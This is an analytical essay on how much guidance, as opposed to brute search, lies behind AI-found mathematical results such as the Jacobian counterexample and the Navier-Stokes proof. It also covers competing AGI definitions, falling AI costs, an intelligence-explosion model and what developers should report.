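If the checker is unreliable, making more attempts doesn't raise the proportion of accepted answers that are correct. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 is correct, and the checker accepts every correct answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. It will accept about ten wrong answers for each correct one. For nine out of ten accepted answers to be correct, it could accept only about one in every 9,000 wrong answers.

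Mathematics suits these methods because Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, can check every step. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one they meant to prove, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out. A disproof can also address the wrong statement. *GPT, the Counterexample Machine* (2026) lists ten conjectures that AI reportedly disproved in 2026, but adds that the disproof of one, the Connes rigidity conjecture, is allegedly invalid because the system used a type of group that the conjecture excludes.

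### How many bits did the guide supply?

We can estimate how well guided a search was by comparing the number of attempts it made with the number that blind search would need. Suppose there is one solution among 2⁶⁰ candidates, and a system finds it after about 2²⁰ attempts. The guide has supplied roughly 40 bits of selection. In general,

bits of guidance = log₂(candidates ÷ solutions) − log₂(attempts)

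This is much the same as the earlier correction to the optimization power measure, which subtracted the score random search would get. At a million attempts a second, blind search would take about 18,000 years on average to find the solution, while the guided search would take one second.

A guide can supply 40 bits by giving modest help at each step. Suppose a solution consists of ten steps with 64 options at each, giving 64¹⁰, or 2⁶⁰, possible sequences. If the guide can always narrow the options to four that include the right one, it supplies four bits at each step, and only 4¹⁰, or 2²⁰, sequences remain. AlphaZero's network narrows the search for a chess move in much the same way.

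The calculation doesn't show where the guidance came from. If the answer was in a model's training data, the model might produce it on the first attempt and get credit for all 60 bits, as Block's lookup table would. Training the guide may also have taken a great deal of compute. So the figure measures how selective one search was, and training has to be accounted for separately.

A harder problem is that somebody has to define the space of candidates. Two counterexamples from July 2026 show how much depends on this.

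### A conjecture about deliveries

The first concerns Goemans' conjecture about sending goods through a network. It's often cheapest to split a shipment among several routes, but the shipment may have to stay in one piece. The conjecture was that any plan that splits shipments could be turned into one that doesn't, at no extra cost and without increasing the load on any link by more than the size of the largest shipment.

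Dmitry Rybin announced a counterexample he had obtained from ChatGPT with four short prompts, which contained almost no mathematics and mostly urged the model to keep going. The network has seven points and nine one-way links, and it carries three shipments of 15, 10 and 15 units. The plan that splits shipments between routes costs 58. Each shipment has only two possible routes, so there are eight ways to send them whole, few enough to check by hand. Those that respect the load limits cost at least 60.

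Ge, Xie and colleagues (*Goemans's Unsplittable-Flow Conjecture*, 2026) investigated why such a small example had been so hard to find. Even with the network fixed and the choice of costs restricted, the numbers that work make up only about one part in 1.2 million of the possibilities (about 20 bits).

The search must also find a network that works. There are about 446 million ways to draw nine one-way links among seven labelled points, and 5,040 of these are Rybin's network with the labels changed. If no other network of that size works, about one in 88,000 of these drawings does, which adds 16 bits. A program that tested a million combinations of network and numbers every second would need about 30 hours to find a counterexample.

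So brute force might have worked, but only for someone who already knew the right network size and how to restrict the costs. Even with ten points and 15 links, there are about 5 × 10¹⁶ ways to draw the network.

Ge and colleagues place ChatGPT's search between blind enumeration and construction from a theory. They found that it had eliminated thousands of candidates before it arrived at this network, and the public record doesn't show how those failures led to the network. If it had tried about 4,000 different networks of the right size, it would have done only about 20 times better than blind search, a gain of about four bits. Once it had the network, though, it assumed a symmetry between two of the shipments and derived conditions that the numbers had to meet, which saved most of the other 20 bits.

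They then worked out such a theory themselves. It starts from a tree, where every destination has only one route and the conjecture can't fail, and adds shortcuts until the routes conflict. When they gave ChatGPT this theory, it found counterexamples starting from 94 differently shaped trees.

### The Jacobian counterexample

The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one point into another. It held that if such a map meets a condition that makes it reversible near every point, it must be reversible as a whole. On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions that he had found with Claude Fable 5. The map meets the condition but sends three different points to the same place.

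The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, explained why it "looks highly unlikely to be located by brute force". A general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has 120 adjustable coefficients. For a map built from such polynomials to meet the condition, up to 1,329 equations have to hold at once. (Tao's post gives 1,299, a slip in the arithmetic.)

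The map consists of three polynomials with 360 coefficients in total. In Alpöge's example, every coefficient is a whole number from −3 to 12. A search that tried only those 16 values for each coefficient would have 2¹⁴⁴⁰ possible maps to check. Only 16 of the example's coefficients are non-zero, but even a search limited to maps with 16 non-zero coefficients in the same range would have about 2¹⁵⁴ candidates, still far too many to try.

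With a better description of the problem, hardly any search is needed. Van den Essen (2026), in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, set out to find essentially the same map by hand. He chose x + x²y + x³z as one of the three polynomials and assumed that the other two contained z only to the first power. At each later step he made what he called the "simplest and most likely choice", until only three unknown numbers were left to solve for.

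He had already seen Alpöge's answer, which gave him the clue that one of the polynomials should factorise. So his derivation doesn't show that the counterexample was easy to find. He had worked on the conjecture since 1985 without finding one.

Tao found a simple idea behind the map. Multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one gives a cubic. Most cubics are products of three linear factors, and any of the three can serve as the linear expression, so three different pairs give the same cubic. After a small change to the cubic, it is still clear which factor is which, so the multiplication is reversible locally but not as a whole. Turning this into a map of ordinary three-dimensional space took another step, which Tao called a miracle. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) later extended a geometric version of the idea to every higher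 dimension.

Nobody outside the project knows whether Fable found the map through an idea like this. Van den Essen noted that it wasn't clear how Alpöge had found it, beyond the use of AI. The size of the search space is strong evidence that the search was guided, but we can't say by how many bits without a count of the failed attempts. AI also hasn't made the whole subject easy. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) describes a month spent discussing the two-dimensional case with chatbots, and reports that no human or AI has settled it.

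### Ten thousand agents

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, looks more like brute force. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, is in effect whether a fluid that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that it can if a smooth outside force acts on it. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem at once and produced the proof in 88 hours.

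OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company directed its agents. It asked some groups to prove that the fluid always stays smooth and others to prove the opposite. Meanwhile, nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on the related Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, and showed that these could produce infinite speeds even without an outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler solution. It encouraged the groups to try different approaches and later passed on each group's most useful insights.

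The agents wrote roughly 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes. The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens they used on all problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices, so the Navier–Stokes share would cost $6.5 million. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine.

That is a lot of computation, but it could cover only a tiny fraction of the possible proofs. Even if every token had been a separate attempt, the agents would have made only about 2³⁷ attempts. At a more realistic 50,000 tokens per attempt, they would have made 2.6 million, or about 2²¹. A proof that involved only 100 choices between two options would have 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, so the guide would have had to supply at least 63 bits of information, and more plausibly 79. The agents could also run code, which can test numerical candidates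 with much less computation, but code can't try every proof either.

OpenAI hasn't said how many attempts failed. It says that the agents tried all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few others, and that the work outside Navier–Stokes used about 170 billion tokens. Apart from the Euler result, OpenAI reports no solutions from that work. The lack of other solutions is weak evidence about what the agents could have done, because OpenAI moved many of them to Navier–Stokes partway through.

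### Where the decisive idea came from

Much of the guidance came from people. Quanta Magazine traces the strategy to two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. While most specialists were using computer simulations to look for infinite speeds, they built an infinite series of well-behaved flows and combined them into one that reached infinite speed. Each flow needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was not smooth, so their result did not meet the prize problem's requirements. The AI systems appear to have supplied the missing step, a way to build such a series that keeps the combined force smooth.

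How much help OpenAI's system had is in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working with Alpöge on the Euler equations with a smooth force and had put drafts of their work into OpenAI's coding tool. According to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*, Buckmaster said he knew of almost nobody else working on this approach. OpenAI says its staff and agents did not see the pair's work before it was released, but that it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

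A hint can greatly narrow a search. OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize problems. Knowing that a problem has just become solvable keeps a searcher from wasting effort on other problems, and knowing which method worked would save far more effort.

The same is true of smaller results. According to *Small Counterexamples to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture* (2026), ChatGPT disproved the conjecture with no human help after the first prompt. But that prompt told it that the Jacobian conjecture was false and asked whether a small counterexample might therefore exist. Mathematicians had already published work connecting the two conjectures.

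Failed attempts can also guide later ones, whereas in blind search a failure rules out only one candidate. *Pierce-Birkhoff conjecture is false* (2026) describes a search by a team of GPT and Claude models working on a conjecture about functions made by joining pieces of polynomials. A failed attempt to prove a positive result supplied a technique that the team used to test for counterexamples. The team first found one in 72 dimensions and then, with more help from ChatGPT, a simpler one in 30. An orchestrating agent decided when to change direction, and other agents who had not seen the earlier discussion reviewed the work.

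### Is invention the remaining gap?

According to Faisal, ARC Prize's organisers cautiously concluded from the year's results that frontier AI can "exhaustively work through open problems once they are formalised". Their examples were the Navier–Stokes proof and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge produced with Claude. They see a remaining "invention gap" in the ability to create new ideas instead of applying known ones. They plan to release ARC-AGI-4, a test aimed at this gap, in the first quarter of 2027.

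"Exhaustively" can't be literally true, because no system could examine more than a tiny fraction of the possible proofs. But the organisers have a reasonable point about what people supplied. For Navier–Stokes, people had stated the problem precisely, invented a promising strategy and built a tool that could check the answer. Chollet and colleagues had argued in January that AI could reliably automate a task if its training data covered the necessary knowledge and the task provided feedback the system could verify, and both conditions held here.

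Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind thinks current models can't make the intellectual "leap" to a truly new idea, according to *« Les IA ne savent pas sauter »* (Imperatrice, 2026). *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reports that the early answer from a test called InnovationEval is "No."

The opposing view is that human invention is also guided search, only slower and harder to observe. Case and Danger treat all problem-solving as search, in brains as well as in programs. Newell and Simon held a similar view. They conceded that search may lie behind even the colour argument for the domino puzzle, which shows how their view might extend to invention. Van den Essen's derivation also reads like a search guided by an expert's sense of what is simple and likely.

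The best example for this side is the unit distance problem. Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In May 2026, an AI system disproved his conjecture about the answer, using methods from algebraic number theory. *Calabi-Yau at 50* notes that specialists in this kind of problem didn't usually use those methods. Nobody had given the system a nearly finished strategy, as Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had in effect done for Navier–Stokes. The system did only apply existing number theory to a new problem, as a sceptic can fairly point out, but much admired human mathematics does the same.

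An experiment could separate the two views by withholding an idea. Researchers could train a model only on work published before 2021, when Martínez-Zoroa introduced his techniques in a dissertation, and give it the Navier–Stokes problem with increasing amounts of computation. If it found the strategy on its own, invention would seem to require only more search or a better guide. If it failed however much computation it had, but succeeded once given a one-paragraph description of the strategy, the invention gap would look real. Testing one idea wouldn't be enough, since only two of the many people who studied these equations thought of this one. The researchers would need to try dozens of withheld ideas and compare the model's success rate with that of human experts.

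Laboratories could provide evidence more easily by publishing complete records of their searches, including the failures. Readers could then see whether the decisive idea came from a person, a paper or an earlier failed attempt, and how many other ideas the system had tried by then.

Invention may be hard to test with ARC-AGI-4. To score it automatically, the designers will need a checker that can recognise a good new idea. A system with access to a similar checker can then generate millions of ideas and keep the ones that pass.

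## What does the distinction mean for judging progress towards AGI?

When AI solves a hard problem at great expense, people disagree about whether the result brings artificial general intelligence (AGI) closer. Often they are answering different questions. Some are asking whether any system can do the task at all, others whether a system can do it for what a person would charge, and others whether it could learn a new task as quickly as a person.

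Performance, cost and the ability to learn new tasks often don't go together. A chess engine on a phone can beat any human player for almost nothing, but it can't learn draughts. A trainee accountant can't yet complete a company's tax return, but will probably learn to within months. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof cost several million dollars, and it is little evidence of how quickly the agents that found it could learn an unfamiliar job. A single score for any of these would leave out most of what we want to know.

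### Competing definitions of AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By this definition, a system trained for every existing job would still fall short if it needed far more practice than a person to learn a new one. The definition doesn't specify which resources count towards efficiency, although ARC-AGI-3 measures it by the number of moves.

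OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition doesn't mention price or learning. A system that did an accountant's job slightly better but cost ten times the accountant's salary might qualify, though few firms would use it. OpenAI has since put less emphasis on the term, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

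*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from a leading psychological theory of intelligence, including reasoning, memory and vision, and gives each 10% of the total score. Speed is one of the ten, but price doesn't count. The score measures learning mainly through long-term memory storage. In 2025, GPT-5 scored 57% overall and zero on long-term memory storage.

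"A Definition of AGI" has a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks "more effectively and affordably" than people. A well-known survey of AI experts used a similar standard, asking when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Definition | What the system must be able to do | Must it be cheap? | Must it learn quickly? |
|---|---|---|---|
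| ARC Prize | Acquire any skill a person can | Not stated | Yes |
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | Not stated | Not stated |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Match a well-educated adult in ten abilities | No | Partly |
| Replacement AI | Almost all tasks, including physical ones | Yes | Not stated |

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used several kinds of definition to check the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under definitions based on performance. It failed under those based on learning or on a full set of mental abilities, and it couldn't be judged under economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Some of that evidence is now out of date because scores on ARC-AGI-2 have risen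 so much since, but newer scores can't determine which definition to use.

Even within one definition, an average can mislead. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall with no long-term memory, which would severely limit it. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) compares ways of combining the scores that give more weight to weak spots. If a system gets full marks on nine abilities and zero on the tenth, its ordinary average is 90%. Averaging the square roots of the scores and squaring the result gives 81%, and the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together, gives zero. The right choice depends on how far strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another, which varies by job.

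### "It was expensive, so it doesn't count"

Critics often dismiss a result because it took an enormous amount of computation. This is a good objection to the claim that AI can now replace people in some job, because an employer would have to pay for the computation. It is irrelevant if the claim is only that AI can do the task, since a correct proof is still correct even if it cost millions to produce.

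The objection can also go out of date quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports an analysis by the research group Epoch AI of the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The cost fell about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a result that costs $10,000 today would cost about $59 in two years.

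If prices keep falling at the same rate, 13-fold a year, a *G*-fold price gap will close in roughly log *G* ÷ log 13 years. GPT-6 Astra cost at least 16 times as much per ARC-AGI-3 game as the human testers. A 16-fold gap would close in about 13 months, and a thousandfold gap in about 2.7 years.

But 13-fold is an average, and individual cases vary widely. Answering a question from a PhD-level science test with 75% accuracy cost about 30 cents in early 2025 and 0.04 cents just under 18 months later. Roodman and Bye put the drop at 725-fold. At the average rate, it would have been about 47-fold.

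The rate also slows. The cost of reaching a score falls about 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competition and better technology bring the price down. How long ago somebody first reached a score therefore makes a large difference to the forecast:

| Assumption | Annual fall in cost | Cost of a $10,000 result after two years |
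|---|---|---|
| Average of all benchmarks | 13-fold | $59 |
| New score, with the fall slowing steadily | 75-fold at first, then 4.7-fold | $28 |
| Score first reached two years ago | 4.7-fold | $453 |
| Mathematics | 16- to 19-fold | $28 to $39 |
| Games | 7- to 10-fold | $100 to $204 |

Other studies give an even wider range. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that costs fall 24.5-fold a year for one mathematics benchmark, MATH 500, but only 3.2-fold for the AIME exam. At the slower rate, the $10,000 result would still cost about $960 after two years.

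Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much smaller fall using an index of list prices per token across the market, adjusted for how capable the models are. The index fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, and not at all in the last seven months of that period. The two findings are compatible because Epoch looked for the cheapest way to reach each score, whereas Zhu followed the whole market, and a newer model may also need fewer tokens for the same task. Zhu says the data can't test Epoch's estimate, because they include only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch's lowest prices.

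Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, which is closer to what a customer cares about. The data were too uncertain to show whether the price had risen or fallen.

Extrapolation is most likely to fail when computation is only part of the cost. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that real work also involves retries, checks and a person who approves the result. Suppose $2,000 of the $10,000 is an expert's fee for checking the answer, and that fee stays the same. After two years the computation costs $47 and the total is $2,047, so the result is about five times cheaper instead of 169 times. Another reader noted that some AI companies sell at a loss. Prices could stop falling, or rise, if investors stopped covering those losses.

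Falling prices also do little for a nearly blind search. If the cost of each attempt falls 13-fold a year, the same money buys 13 times as many attempts each year, or about 3.7 doublings. If we could afford 2⁶⁰ attempts today, it would take another 25 years at that rate to afford 2¹⁵⁴, the number of candidates in even the restricted search for the Jacobian counterexample. A thousandfold gap in price is therefore a poor reason to dismiss a result, but a method whose cost grows exponentially with the size of the problem may never become practical for larger problems.

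### Are cheaper models faster learners?

A model can become cheaper to run without becoming any better at learning. Its developer might use better chips, serve more users at once, or train a small model to imitate a large one. Suppose these changes cut the price of an answer from a dollar to a cent. If the new model needs 500 examples to learn a company's filing system, just as the old one did, it learns no faster.

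Heavy practice on similar problems can reduce the computation a system needs to answer a question, because familiar types of question require little reasoning. The same practice can lower the system's score on Chollet's measure.

Zhu found signs that training on benchmark questions affects estimates of price trends. Six of the nine benchmarks Zhu could check behaved differently for models released in different years, as they would if later models had trained on the questions. Leaving out those six barely changed the ranking of the models, but it reduced the estimated annual fall in prices from 40–59% to 29–32%. The evidence is only suggestive, because models from different years also differ in other ways.

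Price and learning speed sometimes improve together, as they did when Astra solved the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer moves. To find out whether this holds elsewhere, testers have to give models unfamiliar tasks and count how many examples the models need.

### When a costly success looks like general ability

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a system can do almost anything because it has done one very hard thing, much as Hofstadter once assumed that only a general intelligence could win at chess. An AI system's abilities may not be correlated in the way a person's are.

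Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a November 2026 test in which six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, attempted Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, though two of them lead its index of AI capabilities. GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 the same month. One employer's tasks are a small sample, and its standard may be high, but the result shows that a benchmark score can be a poor predictor of performance in a real job.

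A system can also succeed by using a lot of computation to get around a weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". For example, a model that can't form lasting memories can reread all of a project's files before each step. This works for an afternoon, though it uses a lot of computation, and they argue that it breaks down on tasks that require weeks of accumulated context. Similarly, a model with unreliable recall can search the web for facts, but that doesn't help it remember what a client said last month.

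Two kinds of evidence would make a stronger case for general ability. The first is transfer, meaning that learning one task helps with another. The second is sample efficiency, meaning that the system needs few examples. An experimenter could measure both by inventing two related games after the model's training has ended. Some players would learn game A and then game B, while others would learn only B. The results might look like this:

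| | People | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds needed to learn B without having played A | 10 | 40 |
| Rounds needed to learn B after learning A | 4 | 38 |
| Saving from having learned A | 60% | 5% |

The system ends up playing both games well, so it would score as well as the people on an ordinary test. But it needs four times as much practice as they do to learn B from scratch, and learning A first hardly helps it.

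One pair of games would prove little. The experimenter would need many pairs from different fields, including some practical work, and should test the players again a week later to see what they had retained. The AI system should also not have a harness built for those games. A system that matched people under these conditions would be a much more convincing candidate for AGI than one that had solved a single famous problem.

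### When AI does AI research

Efficiency may also affect how fast AI improves. If AI systems can do AI research, each improvement could help produce the next. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Tadepalli (2026) of the research organisation GovAI, presents an economic model of a "software-driven intelligence explosion", in which this feedback keeps accelerating progress even though the number of computer chips and human researchers stays fixed.

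Simpler models measure all research labour in one unit, which implies that enough first-year students could replace a brilliant researcher. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates progress in capability from progress in efficiency. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much research AI produces on those tasks per unit of computation used to run it.

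These definitions differ from the everyday ones. If an AI model starts writing better code with the same amount of computation, Tadepalli counts the improvement as efficiency, because AI could already do the task. In Tadepalli's model, doing a task better and doing it with less computation are interchangeable. So more computation can still make up for lower quality, but only within the same task. That is reasonable when a checker can pick the best of many attempts, but less so when nobody can tell which is best.

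An intelligence explosion requires progress in both efficiency and the range of tasks AI can do. If efficiency improved without limit but AI could still do only half of the research tasks, people would have to do the other half. In Tadepalli's baseline case, total research output could then never exceed about six times what people could produce alone. With 90% of tasks automated, the limit is about 370 times.

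Suppose AI becomes more capable but not more efficient. If the available chips can do the work of 1,000 researchers and there are 1,000 human researchers, the total can never exceed the work of 2,000 researchers, however many kinds of task AI can do. Since each further improvement takes more research than the last, progress eventually slows.

Tadepalli then estimates whether each kind of progress is fast enough. For efficiency, the calculation divides its growth rate by the growth rate of research effort:

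0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07

Both figures are continuous annual rates. A ratio above 1 means that doubling the total research effort more than doubles efficiency, which would be enough to sustain acceleration. The ratio for efficiency is 1.07, just above that threshold.

For capability, Tadepalli uses figures from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR measures task length by how long a skilled person takes, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Since 2023, this length has doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the research work that still required people. Excluding the part of the trend due to extra computing power, the ratio for capability is 3.45, well above the threshold.

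All these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible values:

| Which kinds of progress were fast enough? | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both, producing an explosion | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

Tadepalli stresses that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are too poorly known and come from a different stage of AI development. A firmer finding is that efficiency was the slower of the two in 80% of simulations. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with only 24% for all the other inputs combined.

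Epoch's 13-fold annual fall in price does not fit this model, because it includes the effects of better chips and lower profit margins, while the model assumes a fixed stock of chips. Using it would make efficiency look more than fast enough. Tadepalli's main source for efficiency is *The Price of Progress*, which attributes a fall of about 3.2-fold a year to better algorithms. Combining this with three estimates of progress in training methods lowered the figure to about 2.5-fold. One of those three was only about 1.1-fold, so the estimates differ enough to decide the model's outcome.

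The model implies that a government trying to prevent an explosion should slow efficiency gains first. At the baseline estimate, reducing the efficiency ratio by about 6% would be enough, but the estimates are too uncertain for that figure to guide policy. A government would also struggle to slow efficiency gains without slowing useful cost reductions elsewhere.

The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, and limits on that power could slow progress however cheap AI researchers become. It also assumes that some tasks will always need people. It does not measure how quickly AI learns, although an AI that learns quickly could take on research tasks it was not trained for, increasing the share that AI can do.

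### A dangerous ability can be expensive

Efficiency matters less for judging danger than for judging intelligence. An AI system's ability to design a pathogen or break into a power grid is dangerous even if it depends on clumsy search and costs millions of dollars. Hendrycks and colleagues define "Pandemic AI" and "Cyberwarfare AI" separately from AGI, and note that such systems could arrive before it. Waiting for a system to become general or efficient before taking precautions would therefore be a mistake.

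Cost still limits who can use an ability and how often. A government might pay $10 million for one successful attack, while a small criminal group could not. But if the cost fell 13-fold a year, the same attack would cost about $59,000 two years later. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models. If that remains true of dangerous abilities, high costs will protect the public only briefly.

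How much a high cost protects people also depends on whether an attacker has to pay it more than once. A fraud that needs a long, personal conversation with each victim becomes a mass problem only when each conversation is cheap. Stewart's (2026) upper estimate in *The Epoch Brief* is that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist if they ran on cheap models. By contrast, the high cost of finding a flaw in widely used software protects people only until someone finds one. An attacker who spends $1 million on the search can then exploit the flaw thousands of times for almost nothing.

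Other obstacles may remain even as AI gets cheaper. Someone with the design for a pathogen would still need a laboratory, materials and practical skill. Defenders also benefit from cheaper AI, since they can use it to find and repair the same flaws.

Safety evaluators should spend generously, because a test limited to $10 per attempt could miss an ability that a determined attacker would spend $10,000 to get. They should also report the lowest budget at which the ability appears, because that shows who could use it now and roughly how soon others could. A system that learns quickly needs further tests after release, since it might acquire a dangerous skill from material that the evaluators never gave it.

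### What developers should report

A developer announcing a new result could answer most of these questions by publishing three things. A score-cost curve would show how well the system does at different budgets. A human baseline would show how well people do on the same tasks and what they cost. A learning curve would show how performance on unfamiliar tasks improves with practice. Suppose that two systems produce these results:

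| | Score at $1 per task | Score at $100 per task | Score at $10,000 per task | Examples needed to learn a new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 20% | 45% | 85% | 500 |
| System Y | 40% | 60% | 65% | 12 |
| Typical person | – | 80% | – | 15 |

X beat Y by 85% to 65% and passed the human score of 80%, which is probably what a headline would report. But Y does better on small budgets and learns slightly faster than a person. Neither system can replace the person at the same price. X has the better claim to being AGI under a definition based only on what a system can achieve, while ARC Prize's definition favors Y.

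This kind of reporting would cost more because each test would be run at three budgets instead of one, and runs at a large budget may be too expensive to repeat often enough for a reliable result. Evaluators could save money by running most tasks at low budgets and only a random sample at the highest one.

Prices can change even when the system hasn't, so evaluators should record the date, the hardware and the amount of computation along with the cost. Readers can then recalculate the cost later.

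Human baselines depend on who takes the test, as the dispute over average and successful players of ARC-AGI-3 showed. A report that gave results for beginners, typical adults and experts would be harder to misread, though recruiting experts for long tasks is expensive.

Learning curves are harder to interpret because most developers don't publish their training data, so an outsider can't be sure that a task is new to the system. Inventing new tasks helps, but each set stops being new once developers have seen it, and the people who write the next set may reuse familiar ideas. Comparing learning curves on several kinds of new task would reduce, but not eliminate, the risk of mistaking prior practice for quick learning.

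A law could set a precise condition, such as scoring at least 80% on unfamiliar work for no more than $100 a task, even though a set of curves doesn't provide the definite line that some people will say laws and contracts need. Lawmakers would have to decide whether they were concerned about jobs, rapid self-improvement or dangerous abilities, because each would call for a different condition. Aguilera Briones argues that whoever chooses the definition of AGI can influence company valuations and the timing of regulation, so the choice should be open to public challenge.
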